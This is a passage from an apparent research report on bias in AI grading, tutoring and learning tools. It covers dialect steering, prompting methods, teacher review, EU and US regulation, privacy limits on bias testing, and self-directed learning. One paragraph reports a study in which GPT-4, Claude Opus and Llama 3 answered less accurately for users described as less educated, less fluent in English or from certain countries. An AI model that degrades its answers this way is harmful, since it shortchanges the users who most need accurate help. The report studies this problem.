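*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies this method to African American English (AAE). After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". To find the direction, the researchers ran each model on 7,000 pairs of tweets, one in AAE and one in standard English, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then scrambled the AAE features in the input and restored the normal activations one layer at a time, which showed which four layers mattered most. While the model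 runs, the method changes each of these layers as follows:

new activations = old activations + β × w × v,

where v is the direction from standard English to AAE, w is larger for layers that matter more, and β sets the overall strength.

The test gave each model the start of a tweet and two possible endings, one in each dialect. The table shows how often the model chose the ending in the same dialect as the start. For comparison, it also includes fine-tuning on examples with matching dialects.

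| Model | AAE, unchanged | AAE, fine-tuned | AAE, steered | Standard English, unchanged | Standard English, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% | 45% | 58% | 89% | 89% |
| Phi-3 | 33% | 43% | 57% | 80% | 78% |
| Mistral | 30% | 42% | 50% | 89% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 | 43% | 52% | 61% | 83% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 54% | 65% | 89% | 88% |

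Steering worked better than fine-tuning on every model and had little effect on choices in standard English. But random choice would give 50%, so the steered Mistral was only at chance for AAE. The starting figures are also uncertain, because in the paper's main audit the unchanged Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time, more often than the steered version did in the table.

Three native AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. Steering changed scores on general knowledge and maths tests by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it made Phi-3 worse at predicting standard English, raising its perplexity by 19%.

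The method would suit a writing tool that completes students' sentences, if students can choose the dialect. It is less clear whether a steered model would mark AAE essays more fairly. In the closest test, models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the share of tweets that Phi-4 labelled the same way in both dialects rose from 74% to 86%. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so a school that subscribes to a closed chatbot cannot do it without the developer's help.

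### Instructions and second opinions

Adding instructions to the prompt is the easiest remedy because anyone can do it, but it is unreliable. Models took marks off essays for informal language even when told to ignore it.

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of instructing three models. They gave the models 15 sentences, each in an African American English (AAE) and a standard English version, and asked them to choose adjectives for the writer, suggest a job or decide whether to trust the writer. Another LLM rated the bias in each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the average rating for AAE minus the average for standard English.

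| Instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Act as an unbiased analyst | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Reason step by step about possible bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| One agent answers, one criticises, one revises | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Telling the models to reason step by step and check whether grammar or dialect had influenced their judgement helped Claude but seems to have made Llama more biased. Claude often refused to choose adjectives or names, which lowers its bias score but would be useless in a grader that has to return a mark. Llama usually did choose. With the instruction, it trusted 14 of the 15 writers of standard English and only two of the AAE writers, compared with 11 and seven after the plain question.

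Ullasci and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning brought out Llama's stereotypes. A prompt about dialect may draw a model's attention to it, and a model that follows instructions poorly may then use dialect as evidence. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that naming the dialects widened some gaps. Phi-4 Mini had little bias to remove.

The three-agent method had the smallest gap for every model, perhaps because its critic has a finished answer to check for unsupported claims. The method needs at least three model calls per answer instead of one. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, only the improvements for Claude are clearly larger than chance would produce. The judge was an LLM, so it may have the same stereotypes it was meant to detect.

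Setting an AI grader to mark texts separately instead of side by side takes almost no effort and could reduce dialect bias. Side-by-side comparison widened most of the dialect gaps that Kondapally and colleagues measured.

### Can teachers catch the remaining bias?

Common Sense Media advises teachers to review everything an AI assistant produces, but warns that new teachers may lack the experience to judge it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well teachers correct a wrong mark. The 1,339 Greek teachers in the study saw an exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct. The work deserved either 8 or 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

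When work that deserved an 8 had been given a 5, teachers' own marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. About half of the three-point error therefore remained in both cases, although the teachers could see which answers were correct. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 of a point, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

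Bias is harder to catch than a plainly wrong mark because each biased mark may look reasonable. Goulas and colleagues showed each teacher only one exercise, so their experiment cannot test whether teachers notice a pattern across students. Suppose an AI grader marks one group 0.15 SD too low, a common benchmark for possible bias, and a teacher re-marks every essay. If the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.8, the teacher would need about 280 essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, and re-marking them all would cancel out the time saved by using the grader.

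Teachers may also share the bias or barely check the output. Tan and colleagues cite research linking stereotypes to teachers' lower expectations of English language learners and students with learning disabilities. Du and colleagues cite evidence that teachers tend to pass on AI feedback with few changes.

Human review can reduce bias in other settings. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommended candidates produced a fairer gender balance than the recommendations alone, scoring 0.79 against 0.70 at best (higher is fairer). Recruiters see a list of candidates together, which may make an imbalance easier to notice. Schools could copy this by showing teachers the feedback for a whole class at once, or by pooling what different teachers find. Zhao, Cha and colleagues worked with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i on designs for tools that would let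 educators audit AI together. The next step would be to measure whether such tools help teachers catch more bias.

Training might help too. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to practise questioning it. A warning may still do some good. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), 93% of people who were warned reported noticing errors in an AI's advice, compared with 82% of the others, though the participants were not teachers marking work. A registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI*, should give more direct evidence, since it randomly varies both the name on a student's work and the AI help the teacher gets.

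### Tools built for a particular language

Sometimes the best remedy is a tool trained on local work. In *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning*, Azurmendi, Arregi and Lopez de Lacalle (2025) used 3,200 essays from the Basque Government's advanced language exam. Professional evaluators had marked the essays and added comments and examples of errors. The researchers fine-tuned Latxa, an open Basque model, on 2,600 of the essays and tested it on 300 others. The table shows the model's agreement with the examiners on grammatical and spelling correctness, and how many of the sentences it flagged as wrong actually contained an error.

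| | Fine-tuned Latxa | Original Latxa | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with examiners (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Sentences that contained an error | 66% | 61% | 82% | 73% |

Before training on the marked exam essays, Latxa agreed with the examiners hardly more than GPT-5 did, so most of the improvement came from those essays rather than from the Basque model itself. The other models saw only one marked example and might improve a lot with the same training. The kappa of 0.57 is also below ETS's benchmark of 0.7. GPT-5 was better at finding errors, though mistakes introduced when a computer transcribed the handwritten essays may have helped it. The comparison shows that Basque learners can get a more suitable scorer, but it does not show whether that scorer treats different groups of them equally.

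Many languages lack even the data to test an AI tutoring tool. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) describes tutoring models for ten African languages. The developers had no test set designed for language learning in these languages. They built the teaching material around English and plan to produce it directly in the African languages later.

People can also adapt a general model's output before it reaches a class. *Shiksha Copilot* (Kizilcec, Nambi and colleagues, 2025) examines a lesson-planning tool used in government schools in Karnataka, India. Curators and AI wrote lesson plans in English and Kannada, the main local language, and teachers then adapted them for their own classes. The study involved 23 curators and 1,043 teachers, who used the tool for both paperwork and teaching. A curator can correct a fault once so that hundreds of teachers don't have to find it themselves. However, the tool's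 wide use does not show that the plans were less biased.

### When a fix for one group harms another

Shiksha Copilot is the only one of these remedies that researchers have studied in working schools. The Greek experiment involved real teachers, but in a staged exercise. Researchers have tested the artificial essays, matched pairs, steering, prompts and Basque scorer only on stored texts or benchmark questions, so any effect they have on students' marks or learning is unknown.

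A remedy for bias is most likely to harm some people when it changes how a model treats everyone. For example, prompting a model to answer like a person from a given country can make its answers worse for countries it already matched well. Training an AI tutor to teach better reduced some gaps but widened the gap between students with different first languages.

A remedy can improve one measure and worsen another, even for the groups it is meant to help. In the experiment by Badola and colleagues, the GPT-4 essays with correct guesses brought the average marks of Black and Hispanic students closer to the human averages. But the scorer's agreement with raters on individual essays fell slightly, from a kappa of 0.808 to 0.799 for Black students and from 0.811 to 0.804 for Hispanic students. These drops are small enough to be chance, but an audit of averages alone would have missed them.

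Some remedies improve a model's performance in one dialect without reducing it in another. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that telling a model to answer as an expert teacher improved its performance on questions in both African American English (AAE) and standard English, with a larger gain in AAE. Telling it to recognise dialect also improved its performance in AAE but slightly reduced it in standard English.

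## Who has to test these tools, and what do the rules require?

From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require companies that sell AI for admissions, grading or exam monitoring in the EU to check their data for bias. However, the companies will check their own products, and the requirement does not cover many of the tools that students and teachers use every day.

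### Educational uses the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act regulates a tool according to its intended use. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" uses, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the current legal text, lists four in education:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to schools, universities or training courses
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
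- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples on both sides of the line.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Software that evaluates applications | A chatbot that explains the entry requirements |
| Marking | A grader for tests that count towards a final mark | A language app that learners choose for themselves |
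| Tutoring | An assistant whose reports help teachers decide grades | A study companion for students with dyslexia or autism that does not affect grades |
| Placement | A tool that recommends a class level to teachers | A tool that suggests courses to the student |
| Monitoring | Software that watches for cheating during an exam | A plagiarism checker for homework |

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May. In its examples, which are not exhaustive, marking and tutoring tools count as high-risk if their output affects a grade. The law seems broader, since a tutor that picks the next problem based on a student's answers is arguably using an evaluation to steer learning.

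The Commission excludes plagiarism checkers from the high-risk category because they examine finished work and do not monitor a test, so an AI-writing detector used on homework would probably fall outside it too. A dropout predictor does not fit neatly into any of the four uses, unless a school uses its scores to place students in a particular programme. Lesson-plan generators are not on the list.

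Some tools for the listed uses are also exempt, such as one that only averages grades a teacher has already given. The exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision, but it never applies to a system that profiles people. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

One of the Commission's examples of an exempt tool is hard to defend. In it, a person supervising an online test sees a student repeatedly looking away and asks an AI system whether the behaviour suggests cheating. The Commission treats this as improving the result of a human activity that is already complete. But the supervisor has only a suspicion, and the AI's report could turn it into a formal investigation. If the student looks away because of a disability, software trained on typical cheating behaviour could easily make the same mistake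 as the supervisor.

The Act bans schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A school therefore cannot use a webcam program that reports which students look bored, even if the program is equally accurate for every group.

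### What companies must check

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for and take account of the place and setting where they will use it. A company selling an essay grader in Poland would have trouble meeting this requirement using only American essays.

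Providers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure. For an AI grader, these should include the assumption that past human marks were fair. But Article 10 does not specify a measure of bias or an acceptable gap. One company could set its limit at 0.15 standard deviations and another at 0.5. If both their graders had the same gap, somewhere between those limits, only the first company would report a problem.

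Schools may not see the results for each group either, because the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system's instructions to state how well it performs for specific groups only "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of educational systems to assess themselves through internal control, so no outside body has to approve a system before it goes on sale.

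Many companies build their tools on another developer's LLM, so they may lack the information they need for these checks. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs.

Anyone who repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use can become its provider, so a school that had a general chatbot decide final grades could take on duties it cannot fulfil. The chatbot's developer would not have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

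Public schools and universities will generally have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Students will be able to complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of a decision about them, but those who see only their own marks will rarely know they have a reason to complain.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, which include education. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities needed to apply the rules.

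Many existing tools will have more time to comply. A company that puts a grader on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A private school could therefore keep using an unchanged grader indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include many of those for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

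It is unclear whether replacing the LLM inside a tutor or grader counts as a significant change. It probably should, since audits have found that different LLMs treat the same students differently, but companies have an interest in arguing that it is only an update.

### Civil rights law and official advice in the United States

American civil rights law applies to a biased tool mainly through the school that uses it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including public schools and most colleges. Other federal laws cover sex and disability. A school must still follow these laws when it uses a company's software to make decisions.

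Proving a violation is harder. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. A student who got a low mark from a biased AI grader would have to show that the school meant to discriminate, although the school may not have known about the bias.

In its 2024 publication *Designing for Education with Artificial Intelligence*, the US Education Department advised developers to "proactively and continuously test AI products or services" for discrimination. Whitmer and Beiting considered this a good general principle but said it did not give developers enough detail to run the tests. They had the same complaint about a publication on AI bias by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and a framework from the EDSAFE AI Alliance, which represents education technology companies.

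They proposed that the Department set up a centre to advise schools on choosing fair AI tools, as it already does for student privacy. They also proposed that the Department fund test data and bias tests for developers. They reasoned that school leaders have neither the time nor the training to examine a tool themselves, so they must either reject it or take the risk. Similar programmes cost between $4 million and $30 million a year.

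### Who tests in practice

Testing companies have the longest record of publishing results by group. ETS researchers found that e-Rater gave lower marks than human raters did to TOEFL essays by native speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. At the time, the program had replaced one of two human raters. According to Baker and colleagues, ETS responded by having a second person mark any essay for which the program's score and the first person's differ substantially. If the two people agree, ETS discards the program's score.

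This procedure catches large errors, but it would miss a program that marked every Arabic speaker a fifth of a point too low, because a difference that small would never bring in the second person.

Other companies have less reason to look for bias. Baker and colleagues point out that a company that reports a flaw gives its competitors a sales argument, attracts criticism from journalists and may be sued, and that it can avoid these risks by never checking. A few have published results anyway, sometimes with academics. Others make a general claim of fairness, as Turnitin does for its AI-writing detector, but a school cannot check this without the error rates and sample sizes for each group.

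Academics publish most of the detailed audits, but they tend to study the groups they can get data on. By 2023, most of the research was about race, nationality and gender, and came from the United States. Of the 20 results Baker and colleagues found on other characteristics, such as disability or family income, 15 were American and only two came from outside the United States and Europe. Nobody had yet tested for bias by religion or age, or against the children of migrant workers. The newer studies of race often found smaller gaps than the older ones, perhaps because researchers used to leave small gaps unpublished.

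A company that tests only for illegal discrimination could also miss problems that affect other groups of students. Anti-discrimination laws typically cover characteristics such as sex, race, religion and disability. They do not usually cover living in the countryside or having a parent in the military, but researchers have found models that were less accurate for students in either situation.

Journalists and campaign groups, such as The Markup and Common Sense Media, test products without waiting for companies to cooperate. Their work can get quick results, as when Google switched off its shortcut for behaviour strategies, but it can lead to disputes that outsiders cannot settle.

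Certification could spare schools from judging such disputes. Digital Promise, an American non-profit, has a product certification called Prioritizing Racial Equity in AI Design, which Baker and colleagues cite as an attempt to reduce bias more systematically. As its name suggests, the certification is about design, and a company can follow a careful design process and still produce a grader with a large gap, so a school would also need to see the measured results. In 2024, Whitmer and Beiting were still calling for a certificate that required AI tools to pass fairness checks by independent evaluators.

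### What outside auditors cannot see

Outsiders can compare a commercial tool's replies to different students, but they usually cannot see the company's instructions to the LLM, what the tool adds from school records, or which LLM it uses. An outside audit can therefore show that a tool treats two students differently without showing why.

Predictors are even harder to audit, because outsiders often cannot run them. The Ontario study, for example, had to test a substitute for the college's commercial model, and the two may give different results.

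The AI Act will give officials access to some of this information. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation showing how the systems meet the requirements, and national supervisory authorities can ask for it. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents through those authorities. Academics, journalists and campaign groups, who have found most of the publicly known bias, do not have this right.

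### Privacy against bias testing

Bias testing needs data on who the students are, and Baker and colleagues argue that privacy rules increasingly make such data impossible to get. Some rules prevent companies from collecting data on students' identity, and others make them delete records before anyone knows who passed or graduated. Rules can also discourage research without forbidding it. If researchers need parents' consent to record students' race but not to run a study that ignores race, many will leave race out.

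Baker and colleagues want governments to require the collection of demographic data, with strict safeguards. Companies that followed all the required security practices would get some protection from liability if data leaked. Any educational algorithm with more than about 1,000 active users would need a published check for bias. The researchers expect publication alone to put strong pressure on companies to fix any bias found.

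The case for strict privacy rules is that children cannot take back leaked information, and a record of a disability or a family's finances could follow them for years. A company that holds data on students' race for testing could also use it for prediction, as Wisconsin did. Protecting companies from liability would make it harder for students to get compensation after a leak, even though they had no choice about handing over the data.

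A threshold of 1,000 users would also be too low to find many biases. Suppose teachers mark one essay from each of 1,000 users, their marks correlate at 0.8 with the machine's, and the machine marks one group 0.15 standard deviations too low. If the group makes up 15% of users, the check has roughly a three in four chance of detecting the gap. If it makes up 3%, the chance is about one in four, so the company would probably miss the gap and could truthfully publish that it had found no significant bias.

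EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or family income. But since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed companies and schools to use these data to detect and correct bias, even in tools that are not high-risk. A university could, for example, check whether its AI-writing detector wrongly flags students from one ethnic group more often. The article doesn't require such checks, and it allows them only for bias serious enough to threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

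The company or school may use the data only if artificial or anonymous data would not be good enough. It must limit access, replace names with codes where possible, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These last two conditions protect students but make some tests harder. A company that deletes its data after correcting a grader would need to collect new data when it changed the LLM. It also could not use Article 4a to share students' ethnic origin with a university for an independent audit, though another legal basis, such as the students' consent, might allow this.

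The conflict is smaller for graders, at least, because a test needs a few hundred essays from each group, not the race and disability status of every student who uses the product. An independent body could collect essays from volunteers, have experts mark them, and run many companies' graders on them without giving the companies any personal data. Whitmer and Beiting mention SafeInsights, an American research project that similarly lets researchers analyse student data without seeing the underlying records. Volunteers may not be typical students, though. Testing a dropout predictor also requires years of real records, so schools would have to keep the sensitive data that privacy rules encourage them to delete.

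## What is known about these problems in self-directed learning?

Most audits cover tools that schools, universities or testing companies use, because those organisations hold the essays, marks and student records that an audit needs. Someone who learns bookkeeping from a chatbot at home leaves no such records. This learner also has no teacher to notice a bad explanation and no syllabus to show what the chatbot left out. A biased tool could therefore do more damage than it would in a classroom, but almost nobody has measured whether it does.

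### What counts as self-directed learning

Research on self-directed learning began with adults outside school. In the 1960s and 1970s, Allen Tough, who worked in Toronto, found that adults spend a lot of time on "learning projects", his term for deliberate efforts to gain or improve some skill or knowledge. They read, practise, watch other people and sometimes take a course. Many later writers start from the definition that the American educator Malcolm Knowles gave in 1975. *The Future of Education* (2025), a review of research on AI and self-directed learning, summarises it as taking the initiative, alone or with help, to work out what one needs to learn, set goals, find resources, choose a strategy and evaluate the result.

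The term "self-directed learning" soon took on several meanings. *Self-direction in learning* separates the process, in which learners plan and evaluate their own studies, from the product, a person who goes on learning without instructions. In 1991, Philip Candy distinguished four meanings: personal autonomy, the ability to manage one's own education, control over part of a taught course, and learning outside any institution. D. R. Garrison's 1997 model has three parts: managing tasks and resources, monitoring one's own understanding, and staying motivated.

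These distinctions matter for AI. A student who picks the next exercise in a university's app controls part of a course, but a lecturer still decides what the course covers and how to mark students' work. Someone teaching themselves bookkeeping makes both decisions, and may rely on the same chatbot for explanations and for much of the monitoring.

Many studies of "self-directed" learning involve little self-direction. *Self-Directed Learning in Health Professions Education* (2026), which pools results from studies of health worker training, reports that learners helped choose the resources in only 21% of the studies and took part in assessment in 25%.

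### Is the ideal itself Western?

Critics have long argued that self-directed learning rests on Western individualism. Roe and Perkins (2024), in *Generative AI in Self-Directed Learning*, cite Brookfield's *Self-Directed Learning* (2009) for the view that the idea is bound to one culture, and note that critics say the same of AI models. Much of the early research came from North America, and Brookfield observed in 1986 that most studies had sampled advantaged people.

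In *Self-directed learning*, Brookfield objects to the ideal of the isolated learner, which appeals to people who value self-reliance above everything else. He mocks the picture of learners as "intellectual Robinson Crusoe's" and notes that adults in most studies describe their learning as part of their social networks.

Defenders of self-directed learning reply that it is not specifically Western. According to *The Single Most Popular Theory*, educators in Confucian-heritage cultures have long promoted it successfully, and few Western scholars realise this. This is a good answer to the claim that the idea is foreign to East Asia, but the term may mean something different there. For example, a student who works alone every evening for a state exam manages the effort without choosing the goal. Knowles's definition allows for help from other people, which also weakens the charge of individualism.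 Contrasting an individualist West with a collectivist rest of the world also treats most of humanity as one culture.

*Issues surrounding a heutagogical approach in global engineering education* asks whether self-determined learning is valid outside Western cultures, now that online courses enrol students from all over the world. The question is still open for tools that people use worldwide. A chatbot could suit a learner badly both in its examples and in its assumption that each person studies alone and sets personal goals. Someone who learns a trade alongside relatives might prefer a tool that helps the whole group.

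Brookfield's *Self-directed learning* also singles out learners' authentic control and their access to resources as more important than technique. A chatbot greatly improves access for anyone with a phone and an internet connection, but it may reduce control if it suggests the goals and the learner accepts them because they sound sensible.

### What Roe and Perkins found in 2024

Roe and Perkins carried out a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without calculating an overall effect. They searched four databases for English-language publications from 2020 to 2024 on generative AI and self-directed learning, and included 18, 14 of them from 2024. They report screening 24 and removing five, which should leave 19, so one of these figures is wrong. The studies covered groups such as nursing students, medical students, schoolchildren and managers in software companies.

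They sorted the findings into four themes:

- AI may enhance self-directed learning
- teachers remain important as guides to using it
- AI could personalise learning
- learners should be careful, mainly because of false answers and over-reliance

Almost all the studies were optimistic. In one, a 14-week randomised trial, a custom chatbot improved medical students' self-directed learning. However, Roe and Perkins thought much of the supposed improvement was still theoretical.

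In their advice for practice, Roe and Perkins state that "no studies have addressed the inbuilt biases, cultural orientation, and equity concerns" of AI in education. In context, they evidently mean studies of self-directed learning. The statement would be wrong about education as a whole, because by 2024 researchers had been testing essay scorers and dropout predictors for bias for years.

Eighteen studies are enough to show that the topic was uncommon, but not that nobody had studied it. If a share *s* of all relevant studies addressed these problems, the chance that none of 18 randomly chosen ones would do so is

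(1 − s)¹⁸.

Even if 15% of studies dealt with bias, culture or equity, the sample would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

The sample was not random, either. The search terms were "self-directed learning", "generative artificial intelligence" and their abbreviations. Some researchers write about "autonomous" or "self-planned" learning, and people who audit LLMs for bias seldom use any of these terms. Studies in other languages would also have been left out.

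It is also unclear what "addressed" means. *The Future of Education* cites nine publications for a sentence about privacy and the risk of cultural or linguistic bias. One of them, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues on language learning, is also in Roe and Perkins's reference list and is apparently one of their 18. Some of the 18 may therefore have mentioned bias without testing for it.

### Do the later reviews fill the gap?

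*The Future of Education* is over four times as large, with 77 studies published between 2020 and 2025, and it accepted studies in any language. Nine of them (12%) are on privacy and bias. Judging by their titles, these nine cover topics such as a platform for learning English, self-study in science and engineering, and health workers' opinions of AI. None appears to test whether a tool treats some learners worse. On equity, the review mentions unequal access and says it needs more thorough attention.

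Its figures by country are hard to use because the top ten countries add up to 194 documents, far more than its 77 studies. The figures may count authors instead of studies. They still suggest where the research comes from. China has 59 documents, the United States 47, India 23 and South Korea 20, and no African or Latin American country is in the top ten.

Most of the 77 studies in the review took place in higher education. The review cites only four from continuing education and professional training, where one would expect to find adults who direct their own learning, and three from primary schools. It does not break the studies down by learners' first language, so readers cannot tell how many learners were working in a second language.

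The other reviews add little on these matters:

| Review | Studies | Learners | On bias, culture or equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | 18, in English | Mixed, many of them students | No study addresses them |
| *The Future of Education* | 77, in any language | Mostly higher education | Nine publications cited for privacy and bias risks together |
| Mncube and colleagues | 18, in English | Higher education | Research on equity and inclusivity is limited |

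The third row refers to Mncube, Maphalala and Mkhasibe, in *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, which appeared in January 2026. Their statement about equity relies on a 2022 source, so it is weak evidence about the current state of research. They also say that personalised AI can promote equity by meeting learners' diverse needs, but this is more a hope than a finding.

*A Comprehensive Systematic Review of AI-Driven Approaches to Self-Directed Learning* (Younas, El-Dakhs and Jiang, 2025) identified two risks, dependence on technology and cognitive overload, according to the summary in *The Future of Education*. That summary does not mention bias.

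Research on self-regulated learning, in which students manage how they study but a teacher may set the task, is similarly limited. Media and Learning describes a review that found mostly university studies and little about schoolchildren.

### Choosing a goal

To see how a skewed tool could affect someone with no teacher, suppose Amina, a shop assistant in Nairobi, wants to learn enough bookkeeping to run her own shop. Her first language is Swahili, and she writes to a chatbot in English. She first has to decide exactly what to learn.

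The measurement closest to self-directed learning concerns university choices. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 students by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. For each student, they asked three small LLMs to recommend three universities where the student had a good chance of getting onto a master's programme. Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were in the United States or the United Kingdom. The models tended to recommend social sciences and development studies to women, and engineering and computer science to men. They also recommended more prestigious universities to wealthier students.

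Some skew toward these two countries is reasonable, since they have many well-known universities and some students want to go abroad. The gender difference is harder to defend, because the basic request gave no information about what the student had studied. Shailya and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

Chatbots may skew smaller goals in the same way, but this is an inference. Amina's chatbot might suggest an American software certificate that no employer in Nairobi asks for, or assume she wants an office job. A college adviser who knew the local labour market could correct this. Learners may follow such suggestions, but this is also an inference, since Shailya and colleagues had no real students who could accept or reject them.

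### Finding resources and asking for help

Amina's English could affect the quality of the answers she gets. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had an LLM translate people's real chatbot requests from Chinese into English, each at various levels of fluency. They scored fluency from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 LLMs with downloadable weights. Another LLM rated the answers from 1 to 5, using a good translation as a guide to what the user had wanted.

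More fluent requests got better answers. Each extra point on a dimension of fluency raised the answer's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points, with the largest gains for content and mechanics. Going from the lowest level to the highest on one dimension would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points, compared with about 0.2 for making the model ten times larger. The LLMs rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but weak vocabulary or organisation in a request tended to carry over into the answer.

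These effects were measured, but the evidence for them is limited. An LLM wrote the imperfect English, all the requests were for help with writing or translation, and the LLM judge agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.55). When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers, so grammar itself may not be the problem. They also looked only at the first reply. Amina can ask again, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the extra time and effort are an unfair burden.

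The accuracy of an AI tool's answers may also depend on who the user seems to be. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answered 1,817 multiple-choice questions after reading a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and the models did worse for the users the title calls vulnerable. All three models are now old, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations might hold similar information.

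No study described here measures whether chatbots recommend less suitable books, videos or courses to some learners. This is plausible, since LLMs reflect the most common material in their training data. Amina might get a good explanation of American sales tax when she needs to understand Kenya's value-added tax. A Kenyan syllabus would list the right tax, but a beginner studying without one has no reason to suspect that the explanation covers the wrong one.

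Checking cultural content is especially hard for a beginner. Zhao and Cha could draw on teachers who knew Hawai'i, where AI's mistranslations of Indigenous languages add to the risk. Someone learning a language alone cannot draw on such teachers. *Distributed agency in second language learning and teaching through generative AI* (2024) argues that AI should not be people's main source for learning a language and its culture. The paper bases this on the known cultural bias of LLMs and does not measure what happens to learners who rely mainly on AI.

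### Planning the work

Audits have found that LLMs change the difficulty of an explanation when the prompt describes the student. The claim that this would distort a study plan lasting several weeks is an inference. If a chatbot starts Amina at too low a level, she may spend a month on arithmetic she already uses at work. In a class, she could see that other people had moved on.

Even a suitable plan doesn't help a learner who cannot get the tool to follow it. *Real Learner Data Matters* (2024) describes deaf and hard-of-hearing learners who used a chatbot designed to ask them questions. When it asked them to choose a strategy, three typed their names instead. Seven answered none of its questions, so the conversation stopped. The learners often needed a researcher's help, which defeated the aim of independent learning.

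This study comes closest to providing the missing evidence, because it observed real learners from a group that designers often overlook. The chatbot's long, unfocused replies caused some of the participants' trouble, and at home they would have had no researcher to ask for help. The study does not show that hearing learners would have managed better, and some participants may just have been new to chatbots.

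### Judging the result

A self-directed learner has to decide when the work is good enough, and an AI tool can mislead them by approving poor work or finding fault with good work. *GELLI* (2026) examines a tool for practising conversations in a new language. The researchers checked 154 pieces of its feedback and found that 17 (11%) corrected errors the learner had not made. If false corrections were independent, a learner who got ten pieces of feedback would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one false correction (1 − 0.89¹⁰).

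The 11% is an average, and the study does not compare groups of learners. The researchers excluded another 110 pieces of feedback, 42% of the original 264, because they might have involved pronunciation or speech recognition and there were no recordings to check. If the tool misheard some accents more than others, most of the evidence would be in those 110 pieces.

The tool also helped learners, who said its suggestions made them feel more secure and led them to attempt things they would otherwise have avoided. An occasional false correction may be acceptable for someone who would otherwise not practise at all.

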